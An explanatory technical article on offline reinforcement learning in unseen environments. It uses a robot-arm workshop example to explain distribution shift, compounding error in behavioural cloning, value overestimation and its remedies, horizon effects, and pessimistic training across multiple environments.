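# Offline reinforcement learning in unseen environments: distribution shift, domain randomisation and the limits of varied training data

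## Offline learning, environments and the two kinds of shift

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make sequences of decisions from rewards, numerical scores that measure how well it does. Most RL methods learn by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), the training algorithm must instead produce a policy using only a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes. A policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does next, and in current work it is usually a neural network.

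Policies trained offline can fail for two reasons. First, a policy must act differently from whoever produced its data in order to do better, and this can lead it into situations that the data hardly cover. Second, the policy may run in a different environment from the one where the data were recorded. Researchers often call both problems "distribution shift", which can cause confusion because a remedy for one may not help with the other.

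### A robot arm and its log

Suppose a workshop has a robot arm that pushes metal parts across a bench to a marked spot, and the workshop logs every push for a year. A second workshop buys an identical arm and wants to run it with a policy trained on the first workshop's log.

At each moment the arm and the part are in some *state*: the angles of the joints, the position and speed of the part. The *action* is the movement command that the controller sends. The state then changes according to the *dynamics* of the system (how far the part slides, how quickly the motors respond), and a *reward* follows, say 1 when the part reaches the spot and 0 otherwise. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

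G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the return is about 0.66 if the part arrives on the fifth step and about 0.39 if it arrives on the tenth, so quick pushes score better than slow ones.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these pieces into one formal model: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A real arm seldom has access to the full state. For instance, a camera image shows where the part lies but not how slippery the bench is. In such partially observable problems, a policy can do better if it also uses past observations and actions, which makes it a history-dependent policy.

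Many training methods estimate a *value function* on the way to a policy. The most common form, the Q-function, gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It obeys a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state s′, and E is the average over what might happen. With an accurate Q-function the rest is easy, because the controller can simply choose the action with the highest value. The recursion also means that a wrong estimate for one state spreads to all the states that lead to it.

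### Learning with and without interaction

*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), describes online RL as a loop in which the agent collects experience, typically with its latest policy, and then updates the policy on that experience. If a robot arm's value estimate for a hard shove is too high, the arm tries the shove, the part flies off the bench, and the next update lowers the estimate. Many online methods also reuse old data, but they keep collecting new data.

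In offline RL, the algorithm learns from a fixed set of transitions, each made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and never queries the environment during training. Whatever chose the recorded actions is called the *behaviour policy*. In the workshop, that might be a mixture of human operators and an old control program. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classical aim as a final decision rule for direct deployment, with no later phase of interaction to correct its errors.

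The simplest way to use a log is *behavioural cloning* (BC), which trains a network to reproduce the recorded actions and ignores rewards. The clone will push well if the operators did, but if half of them were careless, it will reproduce a blend of careful and careless pushes. Offline RL uses the rewards to tell these apart, and can in principle join the good beginning of one recorded attempt to the good ending of another. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places offline methods on a continuum from exact copying of the behaviour policy to unconstrained RL.

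People train from logs mostly because trials are too expensive or dangerous. In Levine and colleagues' medical example, a hospital could not let a half-trained policy treat patients, but it has records of past treatments and their outcomes. Trial and error is often feasible with a robot arm, but a cooking robot has to work in many kitchens, and collecting new experience for every skill in every kitchen would take far too long. Data from earlier skills already exist. A robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers may already have most of the data it needs to make one with onions and carrots.

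Training in a simulator shares features with both online and offline RL. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the environment in online RL may be a simulator or a physical system, and that roboticists commonly train a policy in simulation before moving it to hardware. Such a policy may never have controlled the real arm, but its training was online because the algorithm could try any action in the simulator and observe the result. Levine and colleagues see the popularity of this approach as a sign of weakness in offline methods, since many projects would not need to build accurate simulators by hand if recorded data sufficed.

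### Families of environments and the zero-shot test

An ordinary MDP describes one workshop. To study how a policy performs in a new one, researchers need a model of many related workshops, usually a *contextual MDP*. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* with websites in mind, where visitors respond differently according to their age, location or device. In their model, a hidden parameter that stays constant for each visitor determines both the dynamics and the rewards. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a broader version in which the parameter, called the *context*, also affects the starting state and the observations. A context c is drawn from a distribution p(c) at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. For any fixed c, the model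 is an ordinary MDP. For the arm, c would include the friction of the bench, the weight of the parts, the camera position and the location of the marked spot. The policy may or may not have access to c, and in practice much of it stays hidden.

The test is then to train on some contexts and measure return on others. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, state that the training and test sets must have no context in common. In one of their test problems, the shoulder of a simulated two-joint arm sits at one of four points around a circle during training and can sit at any point on the circle during testing. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same design to recorded data from Procgen, a suite of 16 video games in which a program generates each level from a number called a seed. For each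 game they collected data on 200 levels, used 50 others to choose training settings, and tested on a further 100. They built a second benchmark from WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where the context is a customer's written request. In both cases the final measurement comes from running the policy in the test environments, because the recorded data contain nothing about them.

"Zero-shot" means the policy gets no further training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand. It may still use what it observes during the episode, so a policy with memory can adjust to a slippery bench after the first few pushes. The usual target is good average performance across contexts. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes zero-shot generalisation from robust RL, which prepares for the worst environment in a set,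 and from meta-RL, which allows a small amount of experience in the new environment before the policy has to perform.

Researchers commonly report the result as a *generalisation gap*. In the form that Kirk and colleagues give, with R for average return,

GenGap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts)

An arm that succeeds in 90% of attempts on the benches in its log and 60% on new ones has a gap of 0.3, if each success earns an undiscounted return of 1. The gap can be misleading because a policy that acts at random or fails everywhere has a gap of about zero, and the test contexts may happen to be easier than the training ones. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap to supplement test return, not replace it.

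*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) supports this for agents trained online. In the Procgen game heist, the trained policies scored 2.88 on held-out levels after 8 million steps, and uniformly random play scored 3.15. Longer training widened the gap by raising the return on the training levels to 6.94, well above chance, while the held-out return did not change. The held-out score also depends on how actions are chosen. In the game miner, the same networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels when the program sampled actions from their output probabilities and 0.60 when it always took the most probable action, against 1.17 for random play. A gap is hard to interpret without the test return, the random baseline and the rule for choosing actions.

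Theoretical papers also use "gap" for how far a policy falls short of an ideal one. Wang and colleagues compare a policy with the single policy that does best on average over all contexts. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) compares it with the best policy for the one real system of interest. A policy with no generalisation gap can still have a large gap in either of these senses.

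### Policy-induced shift and environment shift

The probability of a whole episode makes the difference between the two kinds of shift visible. For a policy π and starting-state distribution d₀, the probability of a given sequence of states and actions is

d₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

*Policy-induced shift* occurs when a learned policy replaces the behaviour policy, which changes the π factors and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the operators always pushed slowly from directly behind the part. The learned policy pushes faster, catches the part near an edge and sets it spinning. The bench, the arm and the parts are the same as in the log, but the log contains hardly any spinning parts, so the network's estimates for them are guesses. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because a policy that never departed from the recorded behaviour could not improve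 on it. The important property of the dataset is its *coverage*, the extent to which it contains the states and actions that a good policy would need. The standard defence is *pessimism*, the use of deliberately low value estimates for poorly covered actions.

*Environment shift* changes the other factors, or the observations and rewards that accompany them. The second workshop has an oiled steel bench, so the same push sends the part twice as far. A policy that copied the operators perfectly would miss the spot there, even though there would be no policy-induced shift in the original workshop.

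Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, observed that offline RL had concentrated on differences in behaviour within the same environment, and reported that existing methods could lose up to 90% of their performance when the dynamics changed. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) also treats environment shift and coverage as separate quantities, and analyses how they jointly determine whether offline data are informative about a new environment. Usage of the term "distributional shift" is still unsettled. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve it for cases in which part of the data-generating process has changed. By their definition, the difference between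 a log and a learned policy is a coverage problem and not a shift.

In practice the two kinds of shift occur together. Parts that overshoot on the oiled bench come to rest in places that don't appear in the log, so a change in friction also produces a coverage problem. They still need different remedies. Logs from more operators in the first workshop would improve coverage there, but would contain no information about oiled steel.

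### What can change between workshops

Four things can differ in the new environment, and they make different demands on a policy.

*Appearance* is the mapping from states to observations. The second workshop has dimmer lamps and a camera mounted further to the left, so the same arrangement of arm and part produces a different image. The physics and the correct push are unchanged, so the policy has to ignore the difference in the image or compensate for it.

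A shift in *dynamics*, such as heavier parts or a worn gearbox, may change the correct push without changing the image. A single image may not show the shift, so the policy may have to infer it from how the part moves.

The *starting state* changes if parts arrive from a chute on the right of the bench instead of the left, or if a clamp is now in the way. Wibowo and colleagues use the term only for the state at the start of the episode. Unfamiliar states later in the episode result from the policy's own choices or from some other change.

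A new *goal* changes the reward, as when the second workshop needs the parts in a different corner. However well the policy pushes, it needs some indication of which corner to aim for, so the goal usually has to be part of its input.

Wibowo and colleagues add changes to the policy itself, as when engineers compress the network to run on cheaper hardware and its choices alter slightly. They also caution that success under one kind of change is not evidence of success under another. Benchmarks have covered these kinds of change unevenly. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 76% varied the starting state and 53% the appearance, but only 36% varied the reward and 35% the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since rearranging objects or changing the rendering takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Yet changes in dynamics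 may well matter most for a robot that moves between workshops.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

An unseen environment need not be an unusual one. Suppose the log covers 200 workshops picked at random from a large company, and the test uses 100 others picked in the same way. Each test workshop is new to the policy, but the two groups come from the same distribution, and the test is *in-distribution*. The held-out Procgen levels are of this type. If the log covers only the company's European workshops and the test takes place in its Asian ones, with other suppliers and other benches, the test is *out-of-distribution*. So is any move from a simulator to a real robot. (Offline RL papers also speak of out-of-distribution actions, meaning actions absent from the dataset. That usage concerns policy-induced shift.)

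Researchers can describe a shift more exactly when they control the individual factors. If the training benches have friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.6 and the parts weigh between 0.5 and 2 kilograms, a test with friction of 0.4 and a 1-kilogram part requires interpolation, because both values are within the training ranges. A test with friction of 0.9 requires extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues identify an intermediate case, combinatorial interpolation, in which each value is familiar but the combination is new. For example, if heavy parts appeared only on rough benches in training, a policy may have learned to treat weight and roughness as one thing, and a heavy part on a smooth bench would be a new combination. Researchers cannot separate these cases in Procgen, because a seed sets everything about a level at once.

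Domain randomisation trains a policy across many simulators that differ in properties such as mass, friction or sensor noise, which are drawn at random for each episode. The aim is to make the training distribution wide enough to include the target environment. Domain randomisation can be combined with offline learning in three ways. A randomised simulator can generate the dataset. Engineers can also fit the range of simulators to a dataset from the real system, as in the offline domain randomisation that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, or apply the random changes to a dynamics model learned from a dataset, as Ball and colleagues did.

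## Failure in the environment that produced the data

The trained policy can fail even in the first workshop, with the bench, lamps and parts exactly as they were in the log. A policy that copies the operators makes small errors, which lead it into states the operators rarely met. A policy built on value estimates has an additional problem during training, because the algorithm needs values for actions that nobody took.

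### Compounding error in copied policies

Supervised learning normally assumes test examples resemble the training examples. Behavioural cloning can violate this assumption because the clone's own actions determine what it observes next. For example, a push slightly off centre sets a part spinning. The training data contain few examples of spinning parts, so the next push is likely to be worse.

Levine and colleagues give two bounds on the damage, both from work by Ross and colleagues in 2011. Let ε be the probability that the clone chooses a wrong action in a state like those in the log, and let H be the number of steps in an episode, its *horizon*. The best possible bound on the expected number of wrong actions per episode is

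C + H²ε

where C is a constant. An error can occur at any of the H steps and can spoil up to H later ones, which accounts for the square. The bound improves if an expert also labels the correct action in the states that the learner itself reaches, a procedure called DAgger. With ε measured on those states, it becomes

C + Hε

Suppose the clone has a 1% chance at each step of setting the part spinning, and never regains control once it does. The probability that it is still in control after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. Over 100 steps, the expected number of good steps is 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63, so the clone loses about 37. A clone that had learned to steady the part on the next step would lose about one. The quadratic growth is easiest to see when slips are rare. If the chance is 0.1% per step, doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps raises the first clone's expected loss from about 5 steps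 to about 19.

Labels help this much only if the mistake is reversible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, express this with a recoverability parameter, the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The loss is about one step's reward for a spinning part but the rest of the episode's reward for a part on the floor, in which case the DAgger bound on lost reward is also quadratic.

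Foster and colleagues also show that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for some clones. They consider a deterministic expert who follows the same rule at every step, and a clone trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the recorded action a low probability. With n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode is of the order of log|Π|/n. A departure reduces the total reward by at most H, so the expected shortfall grows at most linearly with the horizon. The slip example holds the error rate per step fixed, whereas this analysis holds the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations contain more examples. Quadratic growth can still occur when the expert acts partly at random.

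Robot arms are a harder case because their actions are continuous, and a clone can only approximate a joint command. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the clone's error in use can then exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the horizon. This holds even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself and both expert and clone are smooth and deterministic. Their proof uses two possible systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, so a clone that imitates well must make one of the two unstable. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from such expert data, including offline RL. It describes a worst case, however, and Foster and colleagues found that when they trained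 a clone to control a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, its normalised loss did not grow with the horizon.

Simchowitz and colleagues also find that cloning works if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, and that more complex policies can avoid the bound. One such policy uses *action chunking*, which means it predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries them out before taking another. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) attributes the benefit to stability. In a system that damps disturbances, a policy's own small errors can fade if it does not react to them.

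Experiments suggest that compounding error is only part of the explanation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on unlimited new demonstrations from scripts designed to resemble human operators. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, or half a second of movement, worked. A shortage of data cannot explain the difference. But a policy that chose a new action at every step from an observation up to nine steps old also did well, although it had as many opportunities to err as the policies that failed.

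Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found a similar effect with human demonstrations of 90 simulated tasks. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted an operator's action better than the current observation did, which suggests that people act with a delay. On these tasks, policies that acted on old observations performed as well as chunked policies. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining benefit of chunking in other settings to averaging, since a chunked policy learns many relations between past observations and present actions and behaves like an ensemble. Adding past observations to the input is not equivalent. In Park and Levine's experiments, it lowered the prediction error but could still reduce the success rate.

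### Overestimated values

Offline RL is meant to improve on the operators, so it has to compare their actions with alternatives. Q-learning does this with the *Bellman backup*, which repeatedly replaces the value of a recorded action by

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

with the maximum taken over all actions a′ available in the next state. The log supplies s, a, r and s′. It usually contains only one action in s′, or a few similar ones, so for the rest the network has to extrapolate. Some of its estimates will be too high and some too low, and the maximum favours the ones that are too high.

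In a simple example, no action from state s′ onward earns any reward, so every true action value there is zero. Ten possible actions there are missing from the log, and the network's estimates of their values have independent standard normal errors. The errors average zero, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. With γ = 0.9, the backup adds an average of 1.39 to the estimated value of the action that led to s′, even though that action is in the log. If each earlier state adds new errors of the same kind to the inherited one, the average excess reaches 2.63 after two backups and 3.75 after three, and it approaches 13.8. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 152.

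In practice, errors in Q estimates are not independent, but training a policy to maximise Q still amounts to searching for the largest overestimates. Offline, the agent cannot run new trials to correct them.

Levine and colleagues separate the effects of unfamiliar actions from those of unfamiliar states. During training, every backup starts and ends in a recorded state, so only unfamiliar actions can corrupt the values. Unfamiliar states matter once the policy runs. Their tutorial includes a 2019 experiment in which Kumar and colleagues trained a standard online algorithm on a fixed dataset for a simulated running robot. The return rose early in training and then fell sharply. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, although the curve looks like overfitting.

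### Four remedies

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers developed four responses that later methods still build on. Each requires something different of the dataset.

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues, restricts the choice of a′ to actions like those in the log. Levine and colleagues group it with other methods that keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. These methods assume that good actions are already in the log. If every operator pushed slowly, the learned policy will choose well among slow pushes but will not learn to push faster.

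Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from another group led by Kumar, changes the values instead. Modhe, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations*, describe a loss of this type, which in its basic form is

L = L_TD + β · (E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)])

L_TD is the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman backup, E_π averages over the actions that the current policy would choose, and E_D averages over the recorded actions. Minimising the bracket lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises those of the recorded actions. When the policy chooses as the operators did, the two averages cancel and the penalty disappears. The policy can still choose an unrecorded action if its estimated value stays high enough, so CQL does not strictly confine the policy to the log. But the penalty applies to good and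 bad unrecorded actions alike, and the policy can depart safely from the log only where the network extrapolates well.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov and colleagues, never evaluates an unrecorded action during value training. It learns a second function V(s), which approximates the value of the best recorded action in a state, and uses it in place of the maximum:

L_Q = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²]

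L_V = E[|τ − 1(x < 0)| · x²], where x = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The indicator 1(x < 0) equals 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V settles at the average, but τ = 0.9 makes underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, which moves V towards the highest values. If half of the recorded pushes in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, V settles at 0.9. IQL can therefore join good pieces of different episodes, but only if the log contains each piece and the pieces meet in similar states.

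Model-based offline policy optimisation (MOPO), from Yu and colleagues, trains a dynamics model on the log and uses it to generate artificial experience. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward in proportion to the model's estimated uncertainty, often measured by how much several separately trained models disagree. This lets the policy visit states outside the log, provided the uncertainty estimate rises where the model is wrong. Modhe and colleagues found that disagreement tracked the true error on a simulated hand that manipulates a pen, but reported that an earlier study had found a different uncertainty measure unreliable. The policy's range is still limited because the generated episodes normally begin in recorded states and are kept short to limit the accumulation of prediction errors.

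### From values to actions

Even with these remedies, much research continued to treat value estimates as the weak point. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* with 15,488 training runs across eight environments, varying the amounts of data for the value function and the policy separately. They found that *policy extraction*, the method of turning values into a policy, often mattered more than the method of learning the values.

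One common extraction method, advantage-weighted regression, is a form of cloning that gives each recorded action the weight exp(α(Q − V)), so that better actions count for more. The alternative, DDPG+BC, adjusts the policy directly towards higher Q-values and adds a cloning term to keep it near the data. DDPG+BC matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. On a simulated walker with varied, mostly poor data, it scored 191 against 99 with the same IQL values. Weighted cloning can only blend recorded actions, and a few of them may dominate. An action with weight e¹⁰, for example, counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². The extraction method generally mattered more than the value method, except in a maze with long routes and rare rewards. All the value methods in the comparison already avoided unseen actions, so the finding applies when overestimation is already controlled.

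The same study suggests that compounding error still matters. Park and colleagues let policies trained offline continue to learn online in six tasks, and measured how far the policies' actions differed from an expert's. In many of the tasks, the difference stayed flat on recorded states and shrank only on states that the policy itself visited. The difference on visited states was also the best predictor of the return. Park and Levine's later cloning experiments support this. Rescaling a policy's inputs without changing the information in them left the training and validation errors almost identical but changed the success rate substantially.

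One way to reduce these failures is to collect data with better coverage. When Park and colleagues added noise to the expert that collected the data, offline RL generally improved, even though the recorded actions became worse. For the workshop, a log that includes some clumsy pushes and recoveries may be more useful than one without mistakes.

### More data and longer tasks

Offline RL can fail in the environment that produced its data even when the data are plentiful and cover what a good policy would need. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained on up to one billion transitions per environment, about 1,000 times the usual amount. The four simulated tasks were stacking and moving eight cubes, two versions of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid through a large maze. The researchers replaced camera images with exact states, checked that the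 data had the necessary coverage, and removed test goals that might lie outside the training distribution. None of the four standard methods they tested, which included IQL and cloning, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the cube task. A network with 591 million parameters did not master the tasks either.

The 2025 study blames the horizon. In a test problem with a long chain of states, each with one correct action, standard Q-learning satisfied the Bellman equation about as well as a version that looked 64 steps ahead, yet its values were much further from the truth. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give the reason as an identity. Let e_t be the amount by which the estimates at step t violate the Bellman equation along a fixed sequence of states. With no discount and a known final value, the error in the estimated value at step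 t is exactly

e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{H−1}

Violations of 0.1 at each of 100 steps add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, and to about 1 if their signs are random and independent. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that values are accurate in a long task. In Xu and colleagues' version of the chain, the error of one-step Q-learning grew about a thousandfold as the chain lengthened from 512 to 4,096 states. With random violations of constant size, the error would have grown only by a factor of 2.8.

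One can shorten the sum by adding up the rewards for n recorded steps before relying on an estimate. The price is that the target then includes whatever mistakes the operators made in those steps. Xu and colleagues approximate the squared error at the start of an episode as

(H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · A²

where L is the mean squared violation and A is the average value lost per recorded action. Take H = 1,000 and L = 0.01. With n = 1 the error is about 3.2. With n = 10 it falls to 1 if the operators were perfect, but rises to about 9 if each action lost just 0.01.

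Xu and colleagues therefore extend the sum through a recorded action only if the action's estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several actions sampled from a clone. With offline training alone, this method averaged 40% success on six groups of simulated tasks, compared with 34% and 21% for two competing methods, but it managed only 1% in the largest maze for a four-legged robot. A million further steps of online training raised the average to 74%. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, also vary the length of the backup and report better results than with fixed lengths across 50 tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses a learned model to predict further ahead and outperformed the baselines on 100 tasks from the same benchmark.

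Another approach is to split the task. In Park and colleagues' 2025 experiments, SHARSA used one policy to choose intermediate goals and another to reach them. It and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though they did not master them. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that training on segments of fixed length can make a good policy and a bad one indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. For example, a training objective that scores each ten-step segment separately can miss a push whose bad effect appears at step eleven.

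### Pessimism and the recorded environment

CQL and MOPO are pessimistic in the strict sense, while BCQ and IQL have a similar effect because they stay near the recorded actions. For all four methods, the dataset determines what counts as risky. This suits the problem as Levine and colleagues define it, in which the policy runs in the same MDP that generated the data.

On the second workshop's oiled bench, this caution can spare a push that fails and penalise one that would work. The operators' usual push appears thousands of times in the log, so it incurs little or no penalty. Its high estimated value is correct for the first workshop, but on oiled steel it overshoots. A gentler push would succeed there, but on the original bench gentle pushes left the part short, so the log contains few of them and most earned nothing. A pessimistic method will therefore rate the gentle push low, and more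 data from the first workshop will make that rating more certain.

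## What changes when the environment is new

Adding logs from workshops with an oiled bench is the obvious way to prepare a policy for one, but it can fail in two ways. A learner that merges the logs may choose pushes that look excellent in the combined data but do badly on an average bench. A policy may also do well in every recorded workshop by relying on a cue that is misleading in a new one.

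### Pooled logs and the average environment

Suppose a company merges the logs of many workshops and keeps no record of which episode came from where. Wang and colleagues prove that, to an algorithm that learns from single transitions, the merged log looks exactly like data from one "average" environment. Let μ_c(s, a) be the frequency of state s and action a in the data from context c. The average environment then has the transition probabilities

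T̄(s′|s, a) = E_c[T_c(s′|s, a) · μ_c(s, a)] / E_c[μ_c(s, a)]

where E_c averages over contexts, and its rewards follow the same pattern. This is Bayes' rule at work: given that an operator took action a in state s, the episode more probably came from a workshop where that happens often. A workshop therefore affects the apparent result of an action only as far as its own operators took that action.

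Wang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an example that has two equally likely contexts, one state, three actions and single-step episodes. The contexts could be a rough workshop bench and an oiled one, and the actions a hard, a medium and a gentle push. Operators on the rough bench push hard except in a small fraction ε of cases, when they try a medium push. Operators on the oiled bench always push gently.

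| Push | Rough bench: reward (share of log) | Oiled bench: reward (share of log) | Average in the pooled log | True average over both benches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1 (1 − ε) | −1 (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 (ε) | 1 (0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gentle | −1 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 | 0 |

Hard and gentle pushes appear in the pooled log only where they work, so both look perfect, while the medium push appears only where it earns nothing. A learner that finds the best policy for the average environment will choose hard pushes, gentle pushes or a mixture of the two, and will earn 0 on average, whereas always making the medium push would earn 0.5.

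A larger log of the same kind doesn't help, because it only describes the average environment more exactly. Pessimism doesn't help either, because the medium push is both rare and unrewarded in the log. Wang and colleagues bound the shortfall of a standard pessimistic algorithm on pooled data by two quantities. The first shrinks as episodes accumulate. The second is twice the largest difference between a policy's value in the average environment and its true average value, and it doesn't depend on the size of the log. The example proves that the algorithm fails, which an upper bound that stays above zero cannot do on its own.

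The problem in the example comes from uneven recording. If the operators on both benches had tried all three pushes equally often, the pooled averages would have matched the true ones, and the medium push would have had the highest average. Longer tasks are harder to balance because the bench also affects which states appear in the log.

Wang and colleagues suggest that behavioural cloning avoids the problem, because a clone converges to its teacher's policy whatever the environment, and they connect this with benchmark results in which clones generalised better than offline RL. But the argument holds only if the teacher follows the same rule in every environment, and their own example has two teachers who act differently. A clone trained on the pooled log would push hard about half the time and gently the other half, for an average return of ε/4, which is close to zero. Averaging also requires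 that states from different environments look alike. In Procgen the screen shows much of the level, so averaging probably explains only part of the results there.

### Pessimism in each environment separately

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep each environment's logs separate during training. For each environment, their procedure estimates a candidate policy's value by working backwards from the last step. At each step it subtracts an allowance Γ(s, a), chosen so that with high probability the estimation error is no larger than Γ. The policy's true value in that environment should therefore be at least as high as the estimate. *Pessimistic empirical risk minimisation* (PERM) then selects the policy with the highest average estimate across the environments. The environment labels are used only in training, so the finished policy can run without them.

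With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of PERM against π*, the single policy that does best on average over all contexts, is at most

7 · √(2 log(6N/δ) / n) + (2/n) · Σ_i Σ_h E_{i,π*}[Γ_{i,h}(s_h, a_h)]

Here n is the number of recorded environments, i indexes those environments and h indexes the steps of an episode. N is the number of representative policies needed to closely approximate every candidate policy, which measures the size of the candidate set.

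The square-root term arises because only a sample of environments has been seen. It would remain even if the values in each recorded environment were known exactly, because a policy can suit the sampled environments by luck. Halving the term takes four times as many environments. With N = 1,000 policies and δ = 0.05, the term is about 2.4 for n = 200 environments and 1.2 for n = 800. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative until n exceeds about 1,150, and a neural network would require a larger n because it can represent far more than 1,000 policies. The constants are loose, so the rate at which the term shrinks is more informative than its exact values.

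The double sum measures coverage by adding up the allowances along π*'s path through each recorded environment. In the simplest case, with a separate estimate for every state and action, Γ is proportional to 1/√(m + 1) for an action recorded m times, so 99 recordings reduce it to a tenth of its value for an action nobody tried. Because the sum is divided by n, this part is an average over environments and does not shrink merely because n grows. A hundred extra workshops with narrow logs could even increase it. If the operators in every workshop explore widely enough, and each log holds K episodes, the whole shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√n plus a constant times 1/√K.

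The data must cover π*, which may differ from what a good operator does in any particular workshop. In the example, π* always makes the medium push, but nobody on the oiled bench ever tried one, so labels alone are not enough. Suppose the learner gives each unrecorded push the worst possible reward, −1, and has enough data on the recorded pushes to ignore their allowances. Hard and gentle pushes then average 0, which is their correct value, but the medium push averages −0.5 and PERM rejects it. If the operators on the oiled bench also recorded enough medium pushes, the average would rise to 0.5 and PERM would choose it. Logs from experts who have each adapted to their own bench can therefore be poor training data for a policy that has to work on all of them.

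This also qualifies the earlier point that pessimism ties a policy to the environment where its data was recorded. Wang and colleagues argue that pessimism helps a policy generalise when it is applied to each environment separately, because it then favours actions with good evidence across many environments. Weltevrede and colleagues likewise conclude that, for new environments, how pessimism is structured matters more than how much of it is used.

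PERM has to maintain a separate model or value function for every environment, whereas *pessimistic proximal policy optimisation* (PPPO) processes the environments one after another and keeps only policies. At each stage, it multiplies the probability of every action by exp(αQ), where Q is the action's cautious value from the latest environment, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With one-step episodes and 100 environments, the prescribed α is 0.1. An action worth one point more than another then gains only about 11% in odds relative to it, so no single environment can change the policy much. PPPO returns one of its n policies at random. Its bound has the same two parts, but depends on the number of available actions instead of the size of the policy set, and holds with probability at least 2/3. The bound does not directly cover a robot arm with continuous commands, because the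 number of actions is infinite.

### What the guarantee assumes

Both algorithms require each episode to be labelled by environment, though they don't require the environment's friction or any other property. Many real logs lack even these labels. Wang and colleagues also analyse a version that needs less computation because it merges the n environments into m groups and treats each group as one environment. Merging adds an error that depends on how much the group averages differ from the environments within them. Grouping similar benches may add little error, but grouping rough benches with oiled ones recreates the original problem on a smaller scale.

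The recorded environments must also be independent draws from the distribution that supplies the test environments. The bound gives no guarantee for an out-of-distribution test, such as a move from European workshops to Asian ones. Wang and colleagues leave relaxing this assumption to future work.

Finally, the comparison is with a single Markov policy, which chooses its action from the current state alone. In the example, that policy earns 0.5, whereas a policy that knew which bench it was on would earn 1 by pushing hard on the rough bench and gently on the oiled one. A policy with memory can sometimes recover part of this difference by inferring the hidden context during the episode.

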